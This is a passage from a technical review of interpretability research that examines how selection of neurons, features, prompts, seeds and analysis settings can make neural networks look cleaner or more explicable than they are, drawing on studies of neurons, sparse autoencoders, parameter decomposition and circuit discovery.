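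The ratings covered only 412 intervals from 162 neurons and features because the work was slow. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't even guess what it represented. The median for feature intervals was 12. Bricken and colleagues sampled the whole range because many neurons seem to have one meaning in their strongest examples but not in their weaker ones. They thought their earlier work had relied too much on the strongest examples.

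### From 2% to 90%

Nick Cammarata, who had started the OpenAI project, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026 at the interpretability company Goodfire. Neurons in language models like Qwen3-32B can have positive or negative activations, and the essay counts each sign as a separate "neuron pole." Cammarata estimates that about 90% of Qwen3-32B's poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. The essay puts the share of interpretable neurons in the 2023 project at about 1.7%, by that project's most generous measure.

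| Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | Description scores at least 0.8 (OpenAI) | About 0.3% of neurons |
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | The project's most generous measure (Cammarata) | About 1.7% of neurons |
| One-layer model, 2023 | Blind rating across the whole activation range (Bricken and colleagues) | Median neuron 0 out of 14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 2024 | Best of 25 descriptions, strongest texts plus random ones (Choi and colleagues) | Average score 0.61 |
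| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | One main job, possibly with related offshoots (Cammarata) | About 90% of poles |

The two results for GPT-2 XL differ by a factor of five because the tests differ. A lenient test gave an even higher figure in 2022, when *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* reported that a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis for 35% of the neurons in an ordinary language model. The 2023 counts put the share below 2%.

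The network's design also matters. In the same experiment, a new activation function raised the share from 35% to 60%, although it may have made some other features harder to find. Cammarata reports a larger change in the last layer of the image classifier InceptionV1. Almost none of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret when he first studied it, but 99–100% were after changes to the architecture that left the model's size and training data the same. When he retrained the original architecture, its deep layers were still messy, so better tools alone don't explain the difference.

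For language models, it is harder to tell how much of the increase came from better tools. Descriptions in the 2023 project improved when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised its answers, and Cammarata could use much stronger models. But the 2023 scores fell sharply when the models being explained were larger, whereas Cammarata reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters. Researchers could separate the causes by applying the 2026 tools and criteria to GPT-2 XL and the 2023 ones to Qwen3-32B.

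The largest uncertainty is what counts as one job. Cammarata thinks that most neurons that appear to have several jobs show what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron gradually extends its original job to related ones. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He considers this a single job with offshoots, but a researcher who counted patterns in the text would record at least two. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2020 study of a small language model that found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron. That average doesn't contradict the 90% estimate if each neuron's patterns are related.

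People are good at finding links after the fact, so raters' judgements that texts are related need a baseline. One check would be to mix texts from different neurons and count how often raters still find a single job that unites them. If they often did, the 90% figure would mean much less.

Counting poles rather than neurons also makes the share look higher. A neuron that responds to one thing with positive activations and to a different thing with negative ones counts as two successes. If successes were spread independently, a 90% share of poles would mean that only 81% of neurons respond to a single thing on each side. The two sides are often related. For example, Choi and colleagues found a neuron that separates America's west coast from its east coast.

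Cammarata calls the Qwen3-32B audits preliminary and warns against relying on a single cleanliness score. In the sets he examined more closely, which he describes as relatively small samples, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations were counted. He says the share of neurons with one job changes with layer depth and with how far researchers look into weak activations. Including weak activations usually adds related topics. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats. He is more interested in why things share a neuron than in the exact percentage, which seems right because the percentage depends heavily on definitions.

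### The companion paper and the replies

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts chosen for each token, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. They found that most neurons had only one computational role or one that far outweighed the others, but they acknowledge that some have several unrelated roles.

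Tigges and colleagues also tested whether descriptions written by AI agents could predict a neuron's behaviour. A judge model given a description could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is good evidence that the descriptions are informative, but random text is an easy comparison, because even a broad description such as "the word stop" would rule out most of it. Texts that nearly match the description would be a harder test.

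In another test, the team removed a neuron's strong activations and replaced them with ones simulated from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that a perfect replacement could have repaired. The other 27% is unexplained, as is whatever the neuron does at weaker activations. The team found that the model depends most on strong activations and that these are also the easiest to describe, which makes concentrating on them more reasonable.

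The most detailed reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), used the same kind of removal test on more models. It measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of dense models. A researcher who wants to trace everything a model does with one token therefore has more neurons to examine in a larger model, even though they are a smaller share of the total.

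According to the reply, Tigges and colleagues also left Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's shared expert out of their test. This expert processes every token, but they removed none of its activations. When it is included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%, or 12% if all the neurons are ranked together. This is still a minority, but the original figure covered only the part of the model where the result was strongest. inneratom-ai has announced a separate test of the 90% claim.

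Other researchers had already found neurons more useful than their reputation suggested. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues, a group that includes Transluce researchers, traced circuits through neurons and needed no more neurons than sparse-autoencoder features to reach the same performance. This supports the view that neurons are practical units of analysis, but it is little evidence of how many neurons have a single function.

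In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. In their samples, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% of cases or fewer. One neuron helps a model produce "John" in answers about both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its output, this neuron has a single job, even though the inputs that activate it are unrelated. The automatic description that Choi and colleagues published for it doesn't mention "John".

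testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a different concern, about the texts on which researchers test their explanations. One reason for studying a model's internals is to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations that nobody has tested. A description that works on ordinary web text may not hold in those situations, and a high explained share on ordinary text can't settle the matter.

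### The only circuit behind superposition

Selection can also make networks look more tangled than they are. *Superposition* is the theory that a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature across many neurons, so each neuron helps represent several unrelated features. It became the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons and the main reason for using sparse autoencoders.

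Olah, Cammarata and their co-authors introduced the idea in *Zoom In* with a circuit from InceptionV1, in which a car feature appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car there so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now writes that this circuit "was the only one we showed, and the only one I ever saw". After re-examining it, he concludes that no later neuron recovers the car from that combination, and that they had seen ordinary generalisation. To his knowledge, nobody has published another circuit that would support the idea.

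A sound example would prove only that a network can store features this way, and if Cammarata's new reading is correct, this one doesn't prove even that. It was memorable because it was strange, just as a neuron that responds to both cats and cars is more memorable than one that responds only to cars. Readers couldn't tell how many ordinary circuits the researchers had seen for each strange one.

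This doesn't refute superposition in general. A neuron can have several unrelated functions without superposition, so evidence about such neurons is only indirect evidence about superposition. Neurons also aren't the best units for explaining every network. In AlexNet, an older image classifier, the most important combinations of neurons, found by a standard statistical method, gave more complete and understandable explanations than the most important single neurons, according to *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*.

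### Three remainders in a sparse autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders replace neurons with a longer list of learned features. For a set of activations x, the autoencoder gives

x = b + Σ fᵢ(x)·dᵢ + e,

where b is a constant, fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i, dᵢ is its direction and e is the reconstruction error. Researchers can leave something unexplained in the error, in features that never activate, and in features that activate but have no good description.

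**Reconstruction error.** To see how much e matters, researchers substitute the reconstruction for the real activations and measure the model's loss. They often report

loss recovered = (L_deleted − L_reconstructed) / (L_deleted − L_original),

where L_deleted is the loss when they set the activations to zero. For the autoencoder that Bricken and colleagues studied most, the figure was 79%. With 131,072 features and a weaker penalty on using many at once, it rose to 94.5%.

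Percentages of this kind can make a reconstruction look better than it is, because deleting activations may do enormous damage. In an invented example, deletion raises a model's loss from 3.0 to 11.0, while the reconstruction raises it to 3.4. The loss recovered is 95%, but a loss of 3.4 might be typical of a much weaker model. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, therefore preferred to estimate how much training would give the same loss. He estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually left a model no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda replied that this conversion was sensible but hard to do accurately.

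*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing one layer of GPT-4's activations with the output of an autoencoder with 16 million features made the model perform about as well as it had after 10% of its training. A paper could therefore describe all 16 million features perfectly and still leave out what the model gained from the other 90% of its training.

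**Features that never activate.** Of the 4,096 features in the Anthropic autoencoder, 168 didn't activate on any of 100 million examples. Bricken and colleagues excluded these from further analysis, along with 292 that activated on less than one example in a million and had other unusual properties. Features that never activate contribute nothing to the reconstruction, so leaving out the 168 hides none of the model's behaviour on those examples, though they might activate on others. The 292 rare features do contribute to the reconstruction. The analysis covered 3,636 of the 3,928 features that activated at all, or 93%.

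The number of inactive features depends partly on how many features the researchers chose to train. They should still report it, because the total number of features alone can make the explanation seem much more detailed than it is.

**Features without a good description.** Bricken and colleagues regarded a rating above 8 as quite interpretable, so the median of 12 was a strong result. Weak activations were rated lower and were less consistent with the proposed descriptions. The team also had a language model use each description to judge which tokens the feature or neuron makes more likely. The model was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing, so even the feature descriptions left many effects unpredicted.

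Checking every feature by hand is impractical in larger collections. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that one open set of autoencoders for two Gemma models would need tens of millions of descriptions. Researchers must rely on automated scores or look at a sample. Bricken and colleagues let readers view their features in random order as well as by strength, so that anyone could see typical ones.

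The parts left unexplained at each stage can add up. If a paper reports that 90% of the features it examined have good descriptions, readers also need to know how many active features it excluded and how much worse the model performs when the reconstruction replaces its original activations. Multiplying these percentages wouldn't give the share of the model that researchers understand, because some features matter far more than others. Bricken and colleagues similarly note that each further part of the loss may take more features to explain than the last.

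### Features that return with a new seed

An autoencoder's features would be stronger candidates for the network's real units if every training run found the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same language model and data, changing only the autoencoders' random seed. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features were shared between seeds.

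The network never changed, so this result is about the method. The other 70% of features may still be meaningful, since there may be several good ways to divide the same activity, as *From Plato to Aristotle* suggests for features that rarely match one to one. But a single run produces only one of many possible lists of features, and a researcher who presents only the features that recur would leave out most of that list. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, includes instability across seeds among the main weaknesses of sparse autoencoders, along with inactive and duplicate features.

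Studying only features chosen for their clarity can make the method look more stable than it is. The DNA and Hebrew features that Bricken and colleagues examined closely each had a counterpart in another run with a correlation of 0.92, and a feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, had one at 0.85. These matches are good evidence that the three features are not accidents of one run, but we can't infer from them how often an ordinary feature recurs, because the team chose the three for being clear.

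Neurons can be compared directly across training seeds, without an autoencoder. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* compared every pair of neurons across different runs of the same training recipe, over 100 million tokens, and found that only 1–5% had a close enough match to count as universal. It then studied those neurons in detail, so those results describe the small group that recurs. The high share of neurons with one job in Qwen3-32B doesn't imply that another training run would produce the same ones.

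### Parameter decomposition and transcoders

Some researchers have started to divide a model's weights into parts, instead of its activations. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026), half of them at Goodfire, developed a method that writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, called subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ U_c·V_cᵀ,

where U_c and V_c are two lists of numbers that define piece c. Training favours pieces of which only a few matter for any one token, so that removing the others, in any combination, leaves the model's output nearly unchanged.

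They applied it to a small language model with 67 million parameters and four layers. Of the 38,912 available pieces, 9,972 were active and 28,940, or 74%, were not. On average, the model needed 205 pieces for each token. How well these reproduced the model depended on what the team did with the pieces it considered unnecessary:

| Pieces in use | Loss | Equivalent share of the original training |
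|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unnecessary pieces randomly weakened | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The first reconstruction looks almost perfect, but it uses every piece, so it doesn't test whether a short explanation is enough. The lower rows do test this, and in them much of the model's ability is missing. The table also helps to judge the 2.9% rise in loss that Tigges and colleagues called modest. In this small model, a rise of just under 5%, from 2.71 to 2.84, was equivalent to losing nearly three quarters of the training. The conversion will differ for a larger model, but a small percentage rise in loss can clearly accompany a large drop in ability.

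Bushnaq and colleagues also searched for the most harmful ways to remove supposedly unnecessary pieces. A 20-step search did limited damage, but a 160-step search changed the model's output drastically. They say that the decomposition doesn't withstand the longer search, but argue that complete resistance wouldn't be desirable.

The paper compares parameter decomposition with *transcoders*, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. When each method replaced the neuron layers in all four sections of the model, parameter decomposition produced a lower loss for the same number of active parts, under each of three ways of counting parts. However, parameter decomposition was trained to reproduce the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained in the usual way, to reproduce each layer's output. When both had the same training goal, parameter decomposition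 no longer had a clear lead. The paper still favours parameter decomposition because that method's performance depended less on whether the test matched the training goal.

Both comparisons are legitimate, and the paper reports both. Publishing only the first would have made the method look better on every measure of size, and readers would have had little reason to suspect the training goal. Transcoders may also be closer to neurons than their users assumed. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes many transcoder features in its subtitle as "neurons in disguise".

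In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) has since used the decomposition as evidence in the dispute about superposition. She expects networks to compress features in the channel that connects their layers, but not in the neurons themselves, partly because the method found fewer active pieces in the neuron layers than there are neurons. The model has 12,288 neurons, and the method found 9,972 active pieces even with the attention layers included. If networks packed many more features than neurons into these layers, one would expect more pieces. But the count includes only what the decomposition captured, and the table shows that it missed a good deal. Any features in the unexplained remainder could raise the total.

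### When the scoring pipeline decides the score

Comparisons between these methods often rely on automated scores like those for neurons, so the scores have to reflect the features and not how a team measured them. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues tested this for sparse autoencoders in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (ICML 2026) by varying four aspects of the measurement procedure. Together, these choices changed the scores more than the autoencoder's design did, for all four kinds of score and in both language models tested.

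Detection, in which a model uses the description to judge which texts activate the feature, gave the most stable scores. Fuzzing, in which the model judges whether the right words in a text are highlighted, was unreliable under all conditions. Tigges and colleagues used a form of detection for their 95% result, which makes it more likely that another team would get a similar figure. But stability doesn't make the test stricter, and random text would be an easy comparison every time.

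The scores of individual features can also change while the average stays stable. When van der Ben and colleagues changed the collection of texts or drew a new sample from it, the average score stayed much the same, but different features scored highest. Checking whether the descriptions stayed similar didn't reveal this. If a paper shows its ten highest-scoring features, they were therefore selected partly by chance.

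## Circuits: the choice of task, prompt and analysis settings

A circuit is a claim about how several components together produce a behaviour. Finding one takes more decisions than describing a single neuron, and each decision can lead to a tidier result even if researchers discard no networks.

### How researchers find a circuit

The usual procedure has five steps. Take the name-completion task again, in which the model should answer "Mary" when John hands over the drink.

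1. Write a set of prompts for the task. Pair each prompt x with an altered prompt x′ that has a different correct answer, for instance because Mary now hands over the drink.
2. Choose a number Y that measures the behaviour, such as how strongly the model prefers "Mary" to "John".
3. Score each connection e between two components. To do this, run the model on x, replace only what passes through e with its value on x′, and record the change: S(e) = Y(x, with e taken from x′) − Y(x).
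4. Average the scores over all prompts and keep the connections with the largest effects.
5. Test faithfulness by running the model with only those connections intact and comparing its answers with those of the full model.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats the average in step 4 as an estimate, because a team tests only a sample of the prompts it could have written. Computing exact scores takes two runs of the model for each connection on each prompt. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, so 1,000 prompts would need about 65 million runs. Most teams therefore use faster methods that approximate each score from the slope of Y.

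| Decision | Options | How a neater result can arise |
|---|---|---|
| Task and prompts | Which behaviour to study, and in which wordings | The team picks a task with an obvious solution or drops wordings that give unclear results |
| Measure | A preference between two answers, a probability, or the share of correct answers | The team picks a measure that few connections affect |
| Scores | Exact or approximate, and what to substitute for the original activation | The team picks settings that make a few connections stand out |
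| Threshold | How many connections to keep | The team picks a cutoff that leaves a readable diagram |
| Faithfulness test | What to do with the rest of the network, and which control to use | The team picks a test that its circuit passes |

Trying several tasks, prompts and analysis settings is normal research, but reporting only one of them misleads readers. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* gives an unusually open account of its search for the induction heads of a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. Removing the first set of heads lowered accuracy by 43%, the second set by 77%, and the third set, which had eleven heads, by 100%. Describing only the third attempt would have made the search look much easier than it was.

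The third set also had a numerical threshold for choosing heads, which the paper then applied unchanged to three larger models. Removing the heads selected this way lowered those models' accuracy by 94%, 95% and 100%. This is stronger evidence than the 100% drop in the first model, because nobody had adjusted the threshold to suit the larger models. However, all four models had accuracies of only 1% to 5% before any heads were removed.

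### Tasks with obvious solutions

Critics of circuit research have objected that many of its best-known papers rely on a series of hand-picked demonstrations. They accept that a vivid example helps readers form an intuition. But a network contains a vast number of possible subnetworks, and a team that picks a few coherent ones should account for how many it could have picked. Critics also worry that rewarding the best demonstrations favours methods that do well in the best case over methods that do well on average.

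The same critics object to the tasks. Researchers seldom explain why they chose a particular task, and most of the tasks have solutions that a person could write down in a few lines. Researchers won't have that advantage with the behaviours that people need neural networks for. The critics concede that some of this work, including the analysis of modular addition, leaves little doubt about the networks it examined, but they question what such successes imply about harder cases.

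Research on the reliability of circuits has the same limitation. Three of the 2026 studies in this section use name completion in GPT-2 small, a task for which researchers had already published a circuit.

Prompt wording narrows the claim further. *Certified Circuits* tested GPT-2 small on a harder version of the name task and then on prompts with an added detour, in which one person repeatedly asks the other about a necklace. The model's accuracy was 100% without the detour and 79% with it. A team that used only the prompts without the detour would see only correct answers and learn nothing about the model's mistakes.

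### Attribution graphs and the other three quarters

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, gives a rare estimate of how often its method works. The researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in 2024. They replaced its neurons with 30 million transcoder features, each able to contribute to several layers, and drew *attribution graphs*, which show how the active features led to one output on one prompt.

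In one example, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contains a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, as well as a direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the team suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, the model answered "Sacramento". The team had labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of such changes, so this is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate step.

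The method gave the researchers "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call the published examples success cases and "undoubtedly a biased sample", and use them only to show that certain mechanisms exist. The one-quarter figure is rough, because the researchers found the success rate difficult to quantify and were judging a method they had built. Outsiders judging randomly drawn prompts could find a higher or lower rate.

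In the best-known example, the model activated features for "rabbit" before writing the second line of a rhyming couplet, then ended the line with that word. Suppressing those features changed the ending. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, either the model did not plan or the transcoder had no feature for the planned word. Readers who saw only the rabbit example might conclude that the model always plans its rhymes.

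Even a successful graph omits part of the computation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on the method, reports that the features for Claude 3.5 Haiku reproduced its neuron layers with an error of 21.7%. Error nodes, which nobody can interpret, make up the difference. In a smaller, 18-layer model, the features without error nodes produced the same next token as the original model on 50% of the test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which made it harder by excluding the most predictable words.

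The graphs also copy the original model's attention patterns, so they show what information moved between words but not why the model moved it. The team then prunes each graph to make it readable. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues show what different amounts of pruning cost. Their completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features that are still in the graph:

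| Nodes left in the graph | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The researchers simplify the graphs again for the published diagrams, combining related features into a few labelled boxes and often leaving out what they call "boring" parts, such as features that register that a prompt is about mathematics. They deliberately did not measure how much of the behaviour these final diagrams explain, because the omitted parts are necessary to the model even if they don't interest readers. The scores in the table therefore describe a fuller graph than the one in the figure.

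These gaps matter most when someone uses the method to look for a problem and finds none. Lindsey and colleagues hope that such graphs will eventually help with safety audits, but they write that for now, failing to find dangerous reasoning should lower suspicion only slightly, because the method could easily have missed it.

### When an average hides the inputs

An attribution graph describes one prompt, whereas most circuits describe an average over many. Suppose a connection changes the measured behaviour by an amount d on a share s of the prompts and does nothing on the rest. Its average effect is

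average effect = s · d.

An average of 1 could therefore mean an effect of 1 on every prompt, or an effect of 10 on one prompt in ten. Both connections would get the same score in step 4 and look the same in the circuit diagram.

The informal note *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes a real case in which a sparse-autoencoder feature seemed important for the name task as a whole. The prompts came in two versions, with the person who hands over the drink appearing either first or second in the opening sentence, and the feature was involved in only one of them. The note reports a similar result for steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to push its answers in a chosen direction. The average effect rose smoothly as the vector became stronger, but a considerable share of individual answers moved the opposite way.

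Reporting the spread of the effects as well as their average helps to reveal such cases. For a connection that either has the full effect or none,

standard deviation ÷ average = √((1 − s)/s).

This ratio is 1 if the connection works on half of the prompts and 0.5 if it works on 80%. When Méloux and colleagues calculated exact scores in GPT-2 small, the ratio was often close to 0.5. A typical connection in their data could therefore do nothing on a fifth of the prompts, or it could be active on all of them but more strongly on some. The ratio can be the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires looking at the individual prompts.

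With the most common of the faster approximations, the standard deviation often exceeded the average score. Some of that spread comes from the approximation rather than the model, so a team that uses only approximate scores can't tell whether a connection works on some prompts and not on others.

### Different settings, different circuits

Méloux and colleagues also repeated the whole search many times on the same models. In one test, they drew 100 random samples from a set of prompts, allowing repeats, and used each sample to search for a circuit. The average overlap between two resulting circuits was 0.56, where 1 means identical. The overlap was higher when they paraphrased the prompts (about 0.80) or generated new sets of prompts (0.79). These figures are averages over three small models and up to three tasks.

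The circuits in the first test also matched the full model poorly, giving a different answer on 44% of prompts on average. Unstable results are less surprising when the search hasn't found a circuit that reproduces the behaviour, so the figure of 0.56 may not apply to the most faithful published circuits.

A comparison of analysis settings is more troubling, because the faithfulness scores were nearly equal. The team searched for the year-completion circuit in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with seven combinations of settings. Six of the resulting circuits disagreed with the full model on 19% or 20% of prompts. The smallest of these six had 10 connections, the largest had 28, and they shared only three. A team that had tried all seven combinations could publish the 10-connection circuit as the neatest, with almost no loss of faithfulness. Readers would have no reason to suspect that a mostly different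 circuit did just as well.

Méloux and colleagues note that their measure of overlap treats every connection as equally important, so the circuits might share a stable core of the most important connections and differ mainly in minor ones. They examined one family of approximate methods in detail, but argue that any method that averages scores and then applies a cutoff will turn small differences in scores into larger differences between circuits.

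Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested many more settings on the name task in GPT-2 small, following a plan published in advance. Mahale varied seven choices, including the measure, the threshold, the prompt wording and the method of removing components, and took every option from published software. Psychologists vary their analyses in the same way to check whether a finding depends on the choice of analysis. The options gave 15,840 combinations, or specifications, but only 7,561 of them produced a circuit that met the threshold.

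A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour happens and how widely it is spread. The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs of specifications. The most common statement, from 41% of the specifications, was that the behaviour is in the early layers and widely distributed. The next most common, from 28%, was that it is in a few connections in the late layers. The median overlap between two circuits was 4%.

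Much of this disagreement comes from circuit size. The specifications produced circuits with 10 to 10,000 connections, and the largest contain nearly a third of the model. Circuits with at least 5,000 connections account for about 87% of the cases behind the most common statement. A third of the model and a set of ten connections can have different descriptions without contradicting each other. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the statement, the disagreement fell from 73.2% to 27.1%. The lower figure is a fairer estimate of how often two analysts would disagree about where the behaviour happens.

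Size also distorted the comparison with chance. Among sets of connections of equal size, the real circuits led to different statements in 27.5% of pairs and randomly chosen sets in 42.3%, so the circuits contain information about the model. When all sizes are pooled, the random sets differ in 67.7% of pairs, and the real circuits look less stable than the random ones. This happens because a large random set includes connections to every component in the model and so always leads to the same statement. Mahale reports both comparisons and warns against relying on the pooled one.

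Low overlap would matter less if different circuits did the same job. Mahale discusses work by Bayat Makou and colleagues, who found that circuits with different structures can carry out the same computation. To test this, Mahale checked which prompts each circuit answered correctly. Two circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, counting shared successes and failures. However, two circuits that each succeed on 80% of prompts will agree on 68% of them even if their successes are unrelated. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, was 0.015, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Circuits with similar average scores succeeded on different prompts, so they were not interchangeable.

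Using the same measure throughout reduced the disagreement from 73.2% to 59.4%, more than fixing any other single choice. The analysis seed here determines which prompts the program samples, and fixing it reduced the disagreement by less than 0.1 percentage points. A team that checks its circuit only by changing this seed would miss most of the variation.

Mahale discloses that the study has a selection problem of its own. The threshold removed 78% of the specifications that used one measure and 0.3% of those that used another. As a result, a measure that made up a quarter of the planned specifications makes up more than half of those in the results. The study also covers only one model and one task, and the result could differ for larger models or other behaviours. Mahale has planned a replication on a small Pythia model.

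### A control that depended on one seed

Controls involve choices too. When *Spectral Probe-Circuits* tested its induction heads in three models with about a billion active parameters each, it used one fixed analysis seed to pick the random heads for comparison. An appendix repeats the control with eight more seeds:

| Model | Accuracy with all heads | After removing random heads, reported seed | Average of eight more seeds | Range of the eight |
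|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02% | 0.65–28.30% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12% | 0.75–1.95% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73% | 3.85–15.60% |

In Pythia 1B, removing the chosen heads lowered accuracy to zero. The chosen heads seem to make a difference of 36 percentage points compared with the control at the reported seed, but only 8 compared with the average control at the other eight seeds. Removing one random set of heads lowered accuracy to 0.65%, while removing another raised it to 28.30%. Three further experiments in the paper did not explain why removing random heads can improve this model.

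Nobody seems to have picked the seed for its result. The paper used the same seed for every control, and it gave typical values in the other two models. Fixing a seed in advance prevents a team from choosing a favourable one, but that seed can still give an atypical result by chance. The appendix recommends running at least five seeds whenever a control has a large or unexpected effect. That rule would have caught this case, but it would miss a control that looks normal by chance.

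### Several explanations for one network

More prompts and seeds would make the estimates steadier, but might still not single out one circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's usual tests allow only one explanation of a behaviour. They trained networks small enough for a computer to check a huge number of possible explanations.

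Their main example computes XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this with simple logical steps in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check separately for "only the first" and "only the second". The researchers wanted to know which method their network used and which neurons carried out each step.

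The researchers found 85 different circuits that each reproduced the network's answers perfectly. They then interpreted every neuron in a circuit as a logical step consistent with its activations. This gave an average of about 536 complete interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total for a network with six hidden neurons. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate methods and looking for places in the network that behaved like the methods' steps under intervention. Both methods passed this test perfectly, and together they fitted the network in 159 ways.

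The median number of circuit interpretations grew with the size of the network, from 38 with two neurons in each hidden layer to 910,000 with five. No network had exactly one interpretation. The main chart leaves out networks for which the search found no valid explanation, but an appendix reports them.

A team that publishes one of these explanations will probably choose the one that is easiest to understand. This is a selection even if the team studied a single network and reported every test, because the rejected explanations passed the same tests. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't solve the problem, because size could not single out one explanation in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues also ask why an entirely different explanation should be rejected for having one more component.

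One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. If it helps people predict and control what the network does, they may not care whether another explanation would work as well. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously. It is a good defence of using a circuit as a tool, but it doesn't support the claim that the network actually computes its answer that way, which is what readers usually take a circuit diagram to mean.

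Another reply is that the problem may be limited to toy networks. XOR has only four possible inputs, so it puts few constraints on an explanation. Networks that had to learn several logical functions at once had fewer valid explanations, at least up to four functions. Language models have to do far more. But the researchers also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why it would.

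### Circuits that stay the same

*Certified Circuits* addresses the instability with a method that works with any circuit-finding procedure. The method deletes a random part of the example inputs, searches for a circuit in what remains, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component enters the final circuit only if the searches include it consistently, for example more than 95% of the time. The method leaves out components that the searches exclude just as consistently. It *abstains* on the rest, which also leaves them out.

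The paper proves that these decisions would stay the same after a limited number of changes to the examples. If p is the probability of deleting each example and τ is the required consistency, that number is

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

With the paper's usual settings for image models, p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, this gives r = 1, so the guarantee covers adding, removing or replacing one image. Language tasks have more examples, so the method can delete 99% of them each time and guarantee stability against 59 changes. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

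The method also explains the high agreement across 40 analysis seeds. Even for the ten least stable of the 100 image classes, every pair of circuits overlapped by more than 0.95. Two random selections that each contain a third of a network's components would overlap by only about 0.2. Instability is therefore not inevitable, and a team that reports an unstable circuit could have found a more stable one.

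Part of this stability comes from leaving out the components that cause the disagreement. The explicit selection rule is a clear advantage over choosing a tidy circuit by eye, but the network may still use the omitted components. In the circuit for digital watches, the neurons the method kept respond to watch faces, while many of those it abstained on respond to hands and wrists. The paper calls such cues spurious, but a network trained on photographs may rely on wrists to recognise watches, and an explanation of that network should then include them.

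The same question applies to the accuracy figures. On ordinary test images, the certified circuits identified the correct class 95% of the time, compared with 78% for the full network. On a set of especially difficult images, the circuits were right 94% of the time and the network 7%. Each circuit was tested only on images of its own class, so a circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would get a perfect score for crocodiles. A circuit that correctly classifies most of the images the network gets wrong may be a good detector, but it doesn't accurately represent how the network behaves on those images.

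The 40 seeds also vary only the analysis. A procedure that found the same circuit with all 40 could still find a different one in every newly trained network, as the comparisons of language models trained from different seeds suggest.

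## How often the filtering happens, and how it could be counted

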